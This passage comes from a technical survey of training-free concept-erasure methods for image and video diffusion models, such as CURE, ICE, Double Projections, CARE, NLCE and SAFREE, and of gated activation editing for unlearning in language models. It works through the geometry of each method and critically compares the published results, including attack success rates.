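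To check that $u_1$ carries the style, Chen and colleagues tried removing other SVD directions instead. Van Gogh's style disappeared when they removed the first direction but remained to varying degrees when they removed others. They also added the component instead of subtracting it, which is equivalent to using a negative strength. As they added more of it, prompts for a sunflower and a village that named no artist produced images that looked more like Van Gogh's work. These demonstrations cover few images, but they show that the direction affects the style as well as correlating with it.

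Step 4 is meant to cover an artist's range, but its similarity rule accepts paintings that resemble the first one and skips those that differ most. Multiplying the projections also doesn't completely remove both directions unless they are orthogonal. For example, removing $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ from $(3, 1, 2)$ and then removing $(1, 0, 0)$ gives $(0, -1.08, 2)$, which again has a component of about −0.86 along the first direction. Making the directions orthogonal and projecting once, as Saha and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

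Chen and colleagues tested SAFER on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For styles, they measured how closely each generated image matched the most similar real painting by the artist. The table gives the average similarity.

| Erased style | Target, before | Target, after | Other styles, before | Other styles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Picasso | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
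| Monet | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

SAFER had the lowest target score of the six methods in each case. Chen and colleagues describe the effect on other styles as minimal, which is fair when erasing Monet but not when erasing Van Gogh. UCE kept other styles at 0.53 when erasing Van Gogh, but it left the target at 0.60.

For objects, they erased each of ten classes, such as "airplane" and "cat", and had CLIP classify 200 images per prompt type. On average, CLIP recognised the erased object in 8.2% of images, down from 98.6%. When prompts used synonyms such as "jet" or "aircraft", the rate was 8.0%, down from 83.6%. SAFER handled synonyms slightly better than the fine-tuning method MACE, which left 10.5%. But it reduced accuracy on the other nine classes more, to 91.1%, compared with 97.4% for MACE.

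The nudity test used prompts from I2P, a collection of real prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts, found 376 of them before the edit and 22 after it. MACE left 29 and UCE left 143. Stable Diffusion 2.1, trained on filtered data, produced 197.

### CURE and graded removal

An ordinary projection treats all $k$ directions equally. A direction is either in the subspace, where the edit removes it completely, or outside, where the edit leaves it alone. Graded removal gives each direction its own strength:

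$$h' = (I - U\Lambda U^{\top})\,h, \qquad \Lambda = \text{diag}(\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k).$$

If all the $\lambda_i$ equal $\alpha$, this is the earlier formula. CURE sets them from the singular values, on the reasoning that strong directions define the concept while weak ones may belong to something else. Its steps are:

1. Encode a few short prompts about the target, such as "photo of" and "portrait of" followed by its name, and apply an SVD to the token embeddings.
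2. Compute each direction's share of the energy, $r_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$.
3. Convert the share into a strength, using a setting $\beta$ (the original notation is $\alpha$):

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\beta r_i}{(\beta - 1)\,r_i + 1}.$$

4. Build $U\Lambda U^{\top}$. If the engineer has supplied concepts to retain, restore what overlaps with them.
5. Subtract the result from $I$ and multiply it into the key and value weights of every cross-attention layer.

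At $\beta = 1$ the strength equals the energy share, and as $\beta$ grows every strength approaches 1. Suppose a concept has three directions with 80%, 15% and 5% of the energy:

| Rule | First direction | Second direction | Third direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, $\beta = 1$ | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| CURE, $\beta = 2$ | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| CURE, $\beta = 5$ | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| CURE, $\beta = 100$ | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
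| ICE | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary projection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ICE, the later method in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, comes from the same three researchers as CURE. It has no setting to adjust and uses $\lambda_i = 2\sigma_i/(\sigma_i + \sigma_{\max})$, which always removes the strongest direction completely.

*CURE* compares values of $\beta$ on a difficult case, erasing cats while keeping tigers, lions, leopards and other animals. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the images.

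| $\beta$ | Erased concept still recognised | Other animals recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 96% |
| 2 | 8% | 94% |
| 5 | 6% | 86% |
| 100 | 0% | 86% |
| 1000 | 0% | 85% |
| Infinite (ordinary projection) | 0% | 52% |

Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 removes most of the remaining cats and does little other damage. Going from $\beta = 1000$ to an ordinary projection lowers the recognition rate for other animals from 85% to 52%. This is probably because the weakest directions contain little of the target but still matter for related animals, and even a very large finite $\beta$ leaves some of them in place.

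ICE's results also favor grading over removing every direction found. Without grading, accuracy on other objects fell from 80.3% to 61.4%, while recognition of the erased object fell only from 1.3% to 0.6%. Neither comparison includes an ordinary projection along just the strongest one or two directions, which is simpler and might do as well.

CURE's main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with $\beta = 2$, or $\beta = 5$ for unsafe content, and no retained concepts. The whole edit takes about two seconds. Other results include:

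- **Styles.** With 20 prompts per artist, GPT-4o attributed 30% of the images for Van Gogh to him, compared with 95% before the edit. The figures for UCE and RECE, which repeats a UCE-style edit on embeddings that still produce the concept, were 95% and 80%. A sample question in the later paper offers five artists and demands a best guess. If this test used the same format, random answers would score about 20%.
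- **Objects.** An image classifier recognised the erased object in 1.3% of images, averaged over ten classes, down from 78.2%. RECE did better at 0.3%. Accuracy on the other classes was 79.6% for CURE and 78.5% for RECE.
- **Nudity.** Across all 4,703 I2P prompts, NudeNet found 11 exposed body parts, compared with 646 before the edit and 66 for RECE.

Editing more concepts gradually changes other images. After CURE had erased about 50 artists, images generated from the same prompt and starting noise began to differ noticeably from the originals, although they still matched their prompts.

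Prompts written to recover the concept are a harder test. The table shows how often four such attacks still produced nudity, according to Das Biswas and colleagues.

| Attack | Unedited | UCE | RECE | AdaVD | CURE | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | 98.7% | 66.7% | 38.1% | 10.6% | 10.7% | 10.2% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 33.1% | 13.4% | 11.4% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 46.1% | 16.9% | 17.3% |
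| UnlearnDiff | 69.7% | 43.0% | 65.5% | 27.5% | 28.1% | 26.6% |

CURE and ICE are clearly stronger here than the two older weight edits. But the MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiff attacks still succeed often enough that neither CURE nor ICE is sufficient on its own against a determined user.

AdaVD did much worse in an independent test. Saha and colleagues found that Ring-A-Bell recovered nudity from it 70.4% of the time and UnlearnDiff 71.9%. The gap seems likely to come from differences in how the two groups configured AdaVD. A generally stronger version of Ring-A-Bell does not explain it, since Saha and colleagues' result for UCE was 34.2%, almost the same as in the table. Their comparison leaves out CURE and ICE, so the low figures for those methods come only from the researchers who designed them.

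### Video and diffusion transformers

Newer image and video generators often use a diffusion transformer, which may have no separate cross-attention layers. Text and image tokens instead pass through shared attention layers, which change the text vectors at each step through the network. If only one later layer were edited, information from the text could still reach the image through other layers, so it is more natural to intervene earlier, where the text enters the model.

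In ICE, Das Biswas and colleagues edit the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion, as in CURE. In the video generator CogVideoX, they edit the layer that converts the text embeddings before the transformer uses them. The formula is otherwise the same, $W' = W(I - P)$, where $P$ is a graded operator with a correction for concepts to keep. Sun and colleagues similarly edit embedding layers to apply their rotation to the image model FLUX.

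For video, Das Biswas and colleagues compared ICE with SAFREE and with T2VUnlearning, which fine-tunes the model. The table gives failure rates (lower is better) for the larger of two CogVideoX models.

| Test | Unedited | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, detailed descriptions | 61.8% | 35.1% | 16.5% | 8.8% |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell prompts | 42.5% | 10.6% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
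| Harmful content, five categories | 79.6% | 51.6% | 39.8% | 39.3% |

So a two-second edit matches or beats fine-tuning on nudity, but it is much less effective on the broader set of harmful content. These safety tests erased the phrase "violence, nudity, harm", which may be too vague to give good directions for terrorism or racism. Das Biswas and colleagues say that ICE has the lowest rate in all five categories, but in their results SAFREE has a lower rate on sexual content (30.3% against 39.3%) and T2VUnlearning has a slightly lower rate on violence.

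The result was clearer for objects. On the smaller CogVideoX model, a classifier failed to recognise the erased object 93.1% of the time with ICE and 92.4% with T2VUnlearning. It still recognised other objects 75.4% of the time with ICE, close to the unedited model's 78.4%, but only 54.0% with T2VUnlearning.

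## Protecting what the model should keep

Projecting out a concept also damages other concepts that share its directions, as happened to tigers and lions when the CURE experiment erased cats. A small example shows why, and how much of the damage an engineer can prevent.

### Two overlapping directions

Let the target be $u = (1, 0, 0)$ and let $r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ be a concept to keep. Both have length one, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. Projecting out $u$ turns $r$ into $(0, 0.8, 0)$, so $r$ loses 36% of its squared length.

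One repair is to project out only the part of $u$ that $r$ does not share. That part is $u - 0.6r = (0.64, -0.48, 0)$, which points along $d = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$. Because $d$ is orthogonal to $r$, removing it leaves $r$ intact. But the target becomes $(0.36, 0.48, 0)$, which retains 36% of its original squared length.

An orthogonal projection can erase $u$ completely and leave $r$ intact only if $u$ and $r$ are orthogonal, because the removed subspace must contain $u$ and be orthogonal to $r$.

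The remaining 36% may be less of a problem than it sounds. What is left of the target, $(0.36, 0.48, 0)$, is exactly $0.6r$, so it points in the same direction as the concept to keep. If $u$ stands for cats and $r$ for tigers, a prompt for a cat now works like a weak prompt for a tiger, which many engineers would accept.

A linear map that is not an orthogonal projection can meet both aims. An oblique projection measures the component along one direction and subtracts along another:

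$$T h = h - \frac{d^{\top}h}{d^{\top}u}\,u.$$

This map turns $u$ into zero and leaves $r$ unchanged, but it can distort other concepts. An ordinary projection along $u$ leaves the vector $(0, 1, 0)$ unchanged, while the oblique one turns it into $(0.75, 1, 0)$, so a concept that had no component along the target's direction now has one. If the cosine between $u$ and $r$ were 0.95 instead of 0.6, the result would be about $(3, 1, 0)$.

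### A limit on fixed linear edits

*SCOPE* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this limit for classifiers that are meant to forget some classes and keep the rest. A classifier turns each input into a feature vector $z$, and its last layer multiplies $z$ by a row of weights $w_c$ to get the score for each class $c$.

The proof assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution, with a separate mean for each class and a shared covariance. It also assumes that the features of the retained classes, taken together, extend equally far in every direction on average. The second assumption mainly simplifies the formula, and Cai and colleagues also give a version without it.

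Under their criterion, an edit $T$ deletes the forgotten classes if no linear classifier trained on the edited features can tell those classes apart better than chance. For a linear edit, this means $T$ must send every difference between the classes' average features to zero. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the subspace spanned by these differences. A single forgotten class has no such differences, so the limit applies only to forgetting two or more classes.

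The retention cost is the average squared change in the scores of the retained classes:

$$\text{RC}(T) = \sum_{c\ \text{retained}} \mathbb{E}\left[(w_c^{\top}z - w_c^{\top}Tz)^2\right].$$

Cai and colleagues prove that the lowest possible cost for any linear edit that meets the deletion criterion is

$$\min_T \text{RC}(T) = \sum_{c\ \text{retained}} \lVert P_{\mathcal{U}}\,w_c \rVert^2,$$

where $P_{\mathcal{U}}$ projects onto $\mathcal{U}$. The cost is zero only if the weights of every retained class are at right angles to $\mathcal{U}$. The reason is simple. Since $T$ sends everything in $\mathcal{U}$ to zero, a retained class loses whatever its weights were reading there, no matter what $T$ does in other directions.

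This limit also applies to the oblique map, even though the map keeps $r$ exactly, because the error is averaged over inputs in all directions. If one retained class has the weights $r$ and the edit has to remove $u$, the ordinary projection has an error of 0.36, which is the minimum, and the oblique map has an error of 0.56.

Cai and colleagues tested the formula with two kinds of network on five datasets of objects, faces and speakers. Its predictions explained 93% to 100% of the variation in the measured change. Removing random subspaces of the same size did far less damage, so the damage came from overlap rather than the number of directions removed.

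The limit applies only to edits that treat every input alike. After a fixed projection removed ten speakers from a speaker-recognition network, a newly trained classifier identified the other speakers 80.9% of the time. When a gate applied the same projection mainly to the forgotten speakers, accuracy on the others was 92.4%.

The algebra also applies to any linear layer in a generator, including the key and value matrices that take the prompt embeddings as input. If a fixed linear edit removes $u$ from those embeddings, the matrices no longer respond to $u$, and the output changes for every other prompt whose embedding has a component along $u$. But the formula cannot predict how much worse the pictures will look, because the later layers are nonlinear and a generator has no class scores. The deletion criterion also fits generators poorly, because someone who erases two painters wants the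 model to stop producing images in either style, and does not need the two styles to become indistinguishable.

### Holding listed concepts fixed

UCE, the older weight edit, compromises between removing the target and preserving the retained concepts. It computes new weights that minimise the total squared error in mapping the target to a substitute and keeping the retained concepts' outputs unchanged. When the target and a retained concept overlap, both usually have some error.

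Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, turn preservation into a strict condition instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a substitute embedding $c^*$ for the target's embedding $c$, such as "temple" for "church". Alternatively, list several safe concepts and project $c$ onto the subspace they span.
2. Collect the embeddings of the concepts to preserve. Let $N$ be the projection onto the directions at right angles to all of them, which form the null space of the list.
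3. Replace each key and value matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{W(c^* - c)\,(Nc)^{\top}}{\lVert Nc \rVert^2}.$$

For any preserved embedding $p$, the product $(Nc)^{\top}p$ is zero, so $W'p = Wp$. For the target, $(Nc)^{\top}c$ equals $\lVert Nc \rVert^2$, so $W'c = Wc^*$. Both conditions hold exactly as long as the target is not in the span of the preserved concepts. If $r$ is the only preserved concept and the substitute is zero, the formula gives the oblique map from the example.

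It therefore has the same hidden drawback. When the target lies close to the preserved concepts, $\lVert Nc \rVert^2$ is small, and dividing by it makes the edit large for anything not on the list. A substitute close to the target reduces the edit because it makes $c^* - c$ smaller.

Zhang and colleagues erased ten object classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and used an image classifier to label the generated images. They counted near-synonyms such as "cassette player" and "tape player" as the same class. The classifier recognised the intended object in 85.9% of the unedited model's images. Of the methods in the table, ESD and AGE adjust the model by repeated optimisation, and ConceptPrune removes individual neurons.

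| Method | Target still recognised | Accuracy lost on the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 points |
| ConceptPrune | 5.7% | 32.5 points |
| AGE | 9.6% | 5.6 points |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
| Double Projections | 0.8% | 2.4 points |

On the newer image model FLUX, Double Projections left the target in 1.0% of images and lowered scores on the other classes by 0.6 points. The figures for UCE were 23.9% and 2.2 points.

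Part of the reason for UCE's poor results is that its code edits only the last token of a phrase. When Zhang and colleagues used it to replace "golf ball" with "sphere", the model in effect received "golf sphere" and still drew golf balls in 56% of images. When every token was replaced, erasing the cassette player lowered the other classes' scores by 16.2 points instead of 20.8, still more than the 3.3 points with Double Projections.

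In theory, concepts on the preserved list should lose nothing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the text encoder, which adds information about each token's position and mixes in information from neighbouring tokens. As a result, "church" in a full prompt has a slightly different embedding from the one on the list. The loss was smaller on FLUX, where they edited the embedding layer, which comes before both of these steps.

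Using a broader set of safe concepts improved the results for one target on FLUX. With "factory" as the only substitute for "church", the classifier still detected a church in 12% of images. With both "tower" and "factory", the rate fell to 3%, and the loss on other classes fell from 0.3 to 0.1 points.

Orthogonal Concept Erasure, the rotation method from Sun and colleagues, is subject to the same geometric constraint. A rotation that leaves $r$ in place also keeps the target's cosine with $r$ at 0.6, wherever the target moves, so their formula has to be a compromise, like UCE's.

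### Correcting the direction

CARE, the method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, keeps the form of AdaVD's edit but changes the direction. AdaVD subtracts along the target's own value vector $t$. CARE also records the value vectors of $M$ retained concepts, called anchors, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $B$. It then subtracts along

$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{M}B^{\top}B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t.$$

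The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ along directions where the anchors are strong, and $\gamma$ controls how much. As $\gamma$ grows large, $d$ points along $t$ and CARE becomes AdaVD. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, $d$ becomes the part of $t$ at right angles to all the anchors.

With $t = u$ and $r$ as the only anchor, removing the whole component along $d$ gives these results:

| $\gamma$ | Target's squared length left | Squared length lost by $r$ |
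|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 36% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 6% |
| 1 | 8% | 12% |
| Very large | 0% | 36% |

A middle setting is a good compromise here because the two shortfalls add up to 21% at $\gamma = 0.5$, compared with 36% at either extreme.

Real models behave less smoothly. The next table shows results from a small test that erased the actor Bruce Lee from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The CLIP score measures how well images still matched prompts for Lee, and FID measures how much images of Tom Cruise changed. Lower is better for both.

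| $\gamma$ | Match with Bruce Lee | Change in Tom Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29.99 | 4.09 |
| 0.10 | 30.01 | 4.42 |
| 0.20 | 17.19 | 6.53 |
| 0.50 | 17.27 | 7.56 |
| 1.00 | 17.65 | 10.06 |
| Very large (AdaVD) | 18.95 | 11.72 |

The unedited model scores about 31 for Lee, so the edit has almost no effect at $\gamma = 0.10$. It works best at 0.20 among the settings tried. Lowering $\gamma$ slightly too far to protect other faces would disable the erasure. CARE at 0.20 also removed Lee more thoroughly than AdaVD did, which the simple geometry does not explain.

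In the full tests, CARE usually changed other concepts less than AdaVD. When Bruce Lee was erased, the FID for Tom Cruise was 5.89 with CARE and 13.11 with AdaVD. When Picasso's style was erased, the FID for Caravaggio's style was 4.36 with CARE and 7.05 with AdaVD. CARE had more difficulty erasing several characters at once. With Snoopy and Mickey Mouse as joint targets, it reduced Mickey's CLIP score only to 22.55, compared with 19.93 for AdaVD.

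One set of results fits badly with the claim of better preservation. After CARE erased Snoopy, images of SpongeBob had an FID of 7.42, slightly better than AdaVD's 8.56. But their match with SpongeBob prompts fell from 27.30 to 22.74, while AdaVD left it at 27.25. That is half the drop that counts as successful erasure for Snoopy. It is hard to see how the SpongeBob images could have changed so little by FID and still match their prompts so much less.

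### Putting neighbouring concepts back

Another approach is to erase first and then restore what the neighbours need. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* calls its version NLCE. The main operator is

$$P = I - \beta P_F + \gamma P_N P_F,$$

where $P_F$ is a graded operator for the target, of the kind CURE uses, and $P_N$ is a similar operator for a group of neighbouring concepts. The second term removes the target's component. The third takes that same component, keeps whatever lies in the neighbours' subspace, and adds it back. The settings $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control the two amounts.

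In the example, with both settings at 1 and no grading, the target becomes $(0.36, 0.48, 0)$, the same as when the projection removed only its unshared part. The concept to keep becomes $(0.216, 1.088, 0)$. This restores its full component along $r$ but also adds a component perpendicular to $r$, so the repair is partial. The squared error is 0.23, compared with 0.36 after an ordinary projection.

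NLCE finds the neighbours automatically. It compares the target's embedding with those of a large pool of terms, such as Wikipedia titles, and keeps the closest ones. It then drops terms that are abstract or that few people look up, and uses CLIP to rank the rest by visual similarity. For the bluetick, an American hunting dog, the list includes the beagle, the basset hound and the American foxhound, but also the cartoon character Huckleberry Hound. Someone should read these lists before using them, because the one for alpine sea holly, a flower, contains a Portuguese ship (Flor de la Mar) and the highest point in Kansas (Mount Sunflower).

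Two further stages look for image regions that still respond to the target and set the features there to zero.

The tests used 34 kinds of flower and 94 dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart than a church and a golf ball. The researchers chose classes that the unedited model draws reliably, erased one, and used specialised classifiers to label 25 images of each class. The table compares NLCE with the weight edit RECE.

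| Erased class | Target left, NLCE | Others recognised, NLCE | Target left, RECE | Others recognised, RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine sea holly | 0% | 82.1% | 0% | 64.9% |
| Camellia | 12% | 84.2% | 0% | 70.2% |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever | 16% | 79.1% | 0% | 61.5% |
| Bluetick | 0% | 75.9% | 0% | 73.3% |

NLCE keeps more of the other classes in all four cases, but in two of them it also leaves some of the target. The erased flower often turns into a similar one. After alpine sea holly was erased, the classifier labelled some of the images as Mexican aster, clematis or oxeye daisy. The geometry implies this result when the leftover component points toward the neighbours.

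With ten breeds erased at once, the other breeds were still recognised 91.9% of the time under NLCE, but only 10.2% under UCE. Oddly, NLCE did less harm when erasing ten breeds than when erasing one. This is probably because, with several targets, it first checks which of them a prompt mentions and applies only the matching operators. The edit would then not apply to most prompts for other breeds.

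This also makes it hard to tell whether adding the neighbours back helps. On the dogs, the figure for other breeds stayed at exactly 91.90% as $\gamma$ varied between 0.8 and 1.2, as it would if the edit never ran on those prompts. But in a test with celebrities, the share of other people recognised was 89.6% at $\gamma = 0.8$, about 94.5% at 0.9 and 1.0, and 85.6% at 1.2. Neither test included $\gamma = 0$, which would show what happens without the added term.

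### Sparing the features that move with the target

The methods so far need someone, or some search, to supply the names of concepts to protect. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, look inside the model for whatever the edit would disturb. They use a sparse autoencoder, which they have to train first, and proceed as follows:

1. Find the autoencoder features that are much more active on unsafe prompts than on safe ones.
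2. Subtract these features from an activation, run the result through the autoencoder again, and see which other features change most. These are the coupled features.
3. Compute an orthonormal basis $Q$ for the directions of the coupled features.
4. Add up the contributions of the active unsafe features to get a vector $s$, and subtract only the part outside the coupled subspace:

$$h' = h - \lambda\,(I - QQ^{\top})\,s.$$

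For any $\lambda$, the edit leaves the part of the activation inside the coupled subspace unchanged, but it may change the part outside. Shi and colleagues chose $\lambda = 3$ because they found that lower values left some unsafe content and higher values changed the rest of the image. This setting goes well beyond projection. If $h$ and $s$ both equal $u$ in the example and $r$ is the coupled direction, the component along $d$ goes from 0.8 to −1.6, so the edit reverses the unshared part of the target and doubles its size.

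On the I2P prompts, NudeNet found 646 exposed body parts before the edit and 5 after it. For ordinary captions, the CLIP score fell only from 31.34 to 31.33. If a caption activates none of the unsafe features, $s$ is zero and the edit does nothing, which probably explains much of why the score changed so little. It also means that OrthoEraser is not a fixed linear edit, so the limit in *SCOPE* does not apply to it.

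Shi and colleagues also report an FID of 1.15, against 16.64 for the next best method. They measured the 1.15 against images from the original model. If the older methods' scores use real photographs as the reference, as is common, the comparison means little.

The evidence that the orthogonal step matters is mixed. Shi and colleagues' ablation lists 17 detections and a CLIP score of 30.87 for suppression without that step. These figures, and the FID beside them, are identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for SNCE, an earlier method that edits a single neuron, so the ablation seems to compare OrthoEraser with SNCE rather than with OrthoEraser minus one step. In a more informative comparison, they pushed the edit along the coupled directions instead of away from them. The CLIP score dropped to 26.31, so disturbing the shared directions seems to cause much of the damage.

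### Choosing what goes on the list

The concepts most at risk are those most similar to the target, and protecting them leaves more of the target in place. If a retained concept has a cosine of 0.3 with the target, an orthogonal projection that preserves it leaves 9% of the target's squared length. At 0.6 it leaves 36%, and at 0.9 it leaves 81%.

This may be why the published advice conflicts. Zhang and colleagues recommend a short list of concepts related to the target, because earlier work found that erasing a concept mainly harms closely related ones. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* reports that closely related anchors did worst. Bruce Lee's CLIP score was 22.88 with those anchors and 17.19 with a bank chosen to be separate from the target. Images of Tom Cruise also changed more with the related anchors.

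Both recommendations make sense for their own method. Double Projections can preserve a close neighbour of the target exactly, but unlisted concepts are damaged instead. CARE uses a single direction, and anchors that resemble the target remove most of the target from that direction. But the anchor test covers only one erased person and one other face, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

Protecting a longer list of concepts may not help, and it can restrict the edit. CARE gave similar results with banks of two to ten anchors. In a null-space method, each additional independent concept leaves the edit one fewer dimension to work in. Prompt embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 entries, so protecting 768 independent concepts would leave no room for an edit. For long lists, Zhang and colleagues suggest applying an SVD and protecting only the $k$ strongest directions. The edit may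 then change the listed concepts slightly, by an amount that depends on the largest singular value left out.

Sun and colleagues combine a summary of the token embeddings from 30,000 captions of everyday photographs with a few neighbours of the particular target. They compute the summary once and reuse it for every edit. This protects common words without much computation, but it does little to protect a minor painter who never appears in such captions.

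The effect on concepts that nobody listed for preservation is the least tested part of this work. The nine other classes in the main test of Double Projections were all on its preserved list. Zhang and colleagues also tested seven further classes after erasing the cassette player from FLUX. These lost 0.4 points on average, compared with 4.4 with UCE, and the largest loss was for volleyballs, which fell from 39% to 35%. The paper presents these seven classes as outside the preserved list, but it also describes the list as including one of them, the loudspeaker, so it is unclear how many were unprotected.

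The results for dog breeds are less reassuring. NLCE's published protection list for the bluetick has ten entries, but the test covers 93 other breeds, so most of them were not individually protected. About a quarter of the images of those breeds were no longer recognised as the correct breed. An engineer can check for this before release by collecting twice as many neighbours as the edit needs, protecting half of them and testing on the other half.

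## Smoothing the edit by input, place and step

A fixed edit also harms requests that never asked for the feature, such as one for a tiger after an engineer has erased cats, because the two concepts share directions. An engineer who edits activations while the model runs can avoid much of this damage by letting the strength vary:

$$h' = h - \alpha(x, i, t)\,UU^{\top}h.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $i$ is the position in the image and $t$ is the denoising step. The rule that sets $\alpha$ is called a gate. A hard gate gives only 0 or 1, while a soft gate also gives values in between.

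A gate can misclassify requests. If it switches the edit on for 90% of unwanted requests and 5% of harmless ones, the average damage to harmless requests falls to a twentieth of what it was without the gate, although the affected 5% are damaged as much as before. The other 10% of unwanted requests reach the unmodified model. Gating is therefore worthwhile only if detecting unwanted requests is easier than separating the feature from its neighbours.

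### SAFREE

An early training-free method, SAFREE, varied the edit by token, by step and by image frequency. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, describe a procedure with five parts:

1. Encode keywords for the unwanted concept, such as "pornography", and stack their embeddings as the columns of a matrix $C$. The projection onto their span is $P_C = C(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$, where the middle factor corrects for keywords that are not at right angles.
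2. For each token of the prompt, average the embeddings of all the other tokens and measure how far this average lies from the concept's subspace. If leaving a token out increases the distance, the token was pulling the prompt toward the concept. Flag it if its distance is more than 1% above the mean of the other distances.
3. Replace the embedding $p$ of each flagged token with $P_I(I - P_C)\,p$, where $P_I$ projects onto the span of the averages from step 2. Leave the other tokens alone.
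4. Use the edited prompt for a number of denoising steps that depends on how much the projection changed the prompt.
5. During those steps, compare the low frequencies (the broad shapes and colours) that the original and edited prompts produce, and scale some of them down.

The second projection in step 3 keeps the new embedding within the range of the original prompt, but it can bring back part of the concept. Suppose the concept's direction is $(1, 0)$ and all the prompt's embeddings lie along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The token $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$ after the first projection and $(1.92, 2.56)$ after the second, so 64% of the removed component returns. With one concept direction, the share that returns equals the share of that direction's squared length that lies outside the prompt's span. Removal should therefore work better when a prompt names the concept outright than when it only hints at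 it.

The rule in step 4 is less flexible than it sounds. The edited prompt applies up to step

$$t' = 10 \cdot \text{sigmoid}\left(1 - \cos(p, p_{\text{proj}})\right),$$

where the sigmoid function converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the projection leaves the prompt's direction unchanged, $t'$ is 5. If it turns the prompt by a right angle, $t'$ is about 7.3. So the rule changes the length of the edit by only about two steps, in a run that usually has 50 or more. These seem to be the earliest steps, because Yoon and colleagues number the initial noise as zero.

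Step 5 is unclear in the paper because the formula scales down frequencies where the edited version is stronger, while the text describes the opposite. Checking the code would help anyone reimplementing SAFREE.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAFREE cut the success rate of nudity prompts from 83.1% to 11.4% for Ring-A-Bell and from 95.7% to 58.5% for MMA-Diffusion. The CLIP score for ordinary captions fell only from 31.3 to 31.1. Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing flagged tokens with an empty embedding, without the later steps. This cruder edit did better against MMA-Diffusion (51.2%) but worse against P4D (43.0%, compared with 38.4% for the full method). They report that using a variable number of steps improved image quality but slightly weakened the filtering.

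Later tests showed larger weaknesses. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, used a vision-language model to judge images for seven kinds of harmful content. Their safety rate is the share of images that are safe or only partly harmful, with images that no longer show what the prompt asked for counted as failures. SAFREE raised the average rate from 35.0% to 54.5% when it removed one kind at a time, but only to 41.9% when it removed all seven together. Kil and colleagues attribute much of that drop to images that lost their meaning. This fits the method's geometry, since more keywords make a larger subspace, so the projection removes more of each flagged token.

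On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, SAFREE raised the rate only from 41.2% to 47.9%, while the weight edit RECE reached 51.0%. Gong (2026) argues in *Dynamic Eraser for Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that token-editing methods depend on finding explicit words and often miss meaning that comes from context. Gong does not compare against SAFREE, but the results from Kil and colleagues are consistent with this criticism. For harassment, which a prompt can easily imply without explicit words, SAFREE's safety rate was 28.3%, compared with 25.0% with no edit.

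### A gate on the whole question

A language model's gate can use the user's entire question before the model starts to answer. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, called GUARD-IT. Before deployment, the engineer groups the documents to forget by topic, using a small separate encoder that gives similar texts similar vectors. The engineer then averages the language model's activations over each group.

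When a question arrives, the same encoder compares it with the centre of every group. If no cosine similarity reaches 0.55, the model runs normally. Otherwise, the method averages the stored activations of the matching groups, removes the part along the average activation of the retained documents, and rescales the result to a typical activation length. Call this vector $v$. The edit at one layer is

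$$h' = (h - \alpha v)\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h - \alpha v \rVert}.$$

The fraction restores the original length, so the edit only rotates the activation. With $v = (5, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the activation $(3, 4)$ becomes about $(2.24, 4.47)$, and $(0, 5)$, which has no component along $v$, becomes about $(-0.98, 4.90)$. An orthogonal projection would leave $(0, 5)$ unchanged. GUARD-IT subtracts the same amount whatever the activation contains, so it depends much more on its gate than a projection would.

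The main test used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. On a forgetting score from 0 to 1, removing 1% of the authors raised a one-billion-parameter model from 0.07 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 for a model never trained on those authors. General usefulness stayed at 0.60. The edited eight-billion-parameter model reached only 0.54, and in one published example it still correctly named the jobs of an author's parents.

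When Turani and colleagues removed both the gate and the topic groups, usefulness fell from 0.60 to 0.00 on the smallest model and from 0.67 to 0.52 on one with three billion parameters. This doesn't show the effect of the gate alone, which their test of different thresholds examines more directly. At thresholds of 0.3 or below, the gate switched on for many unrelated questions, and both usefulness and fluency fell as the edit grew stronger. At 0.5 and 0.6, both held up.

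They also kept the gate but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse, and the forgetting score was only 0.13. Part of the difference arises because the score uses the probability of the true answer as well as the text the model writes. Still, the result shows that detecting a question and suppressing the knowledge are separate tasks.

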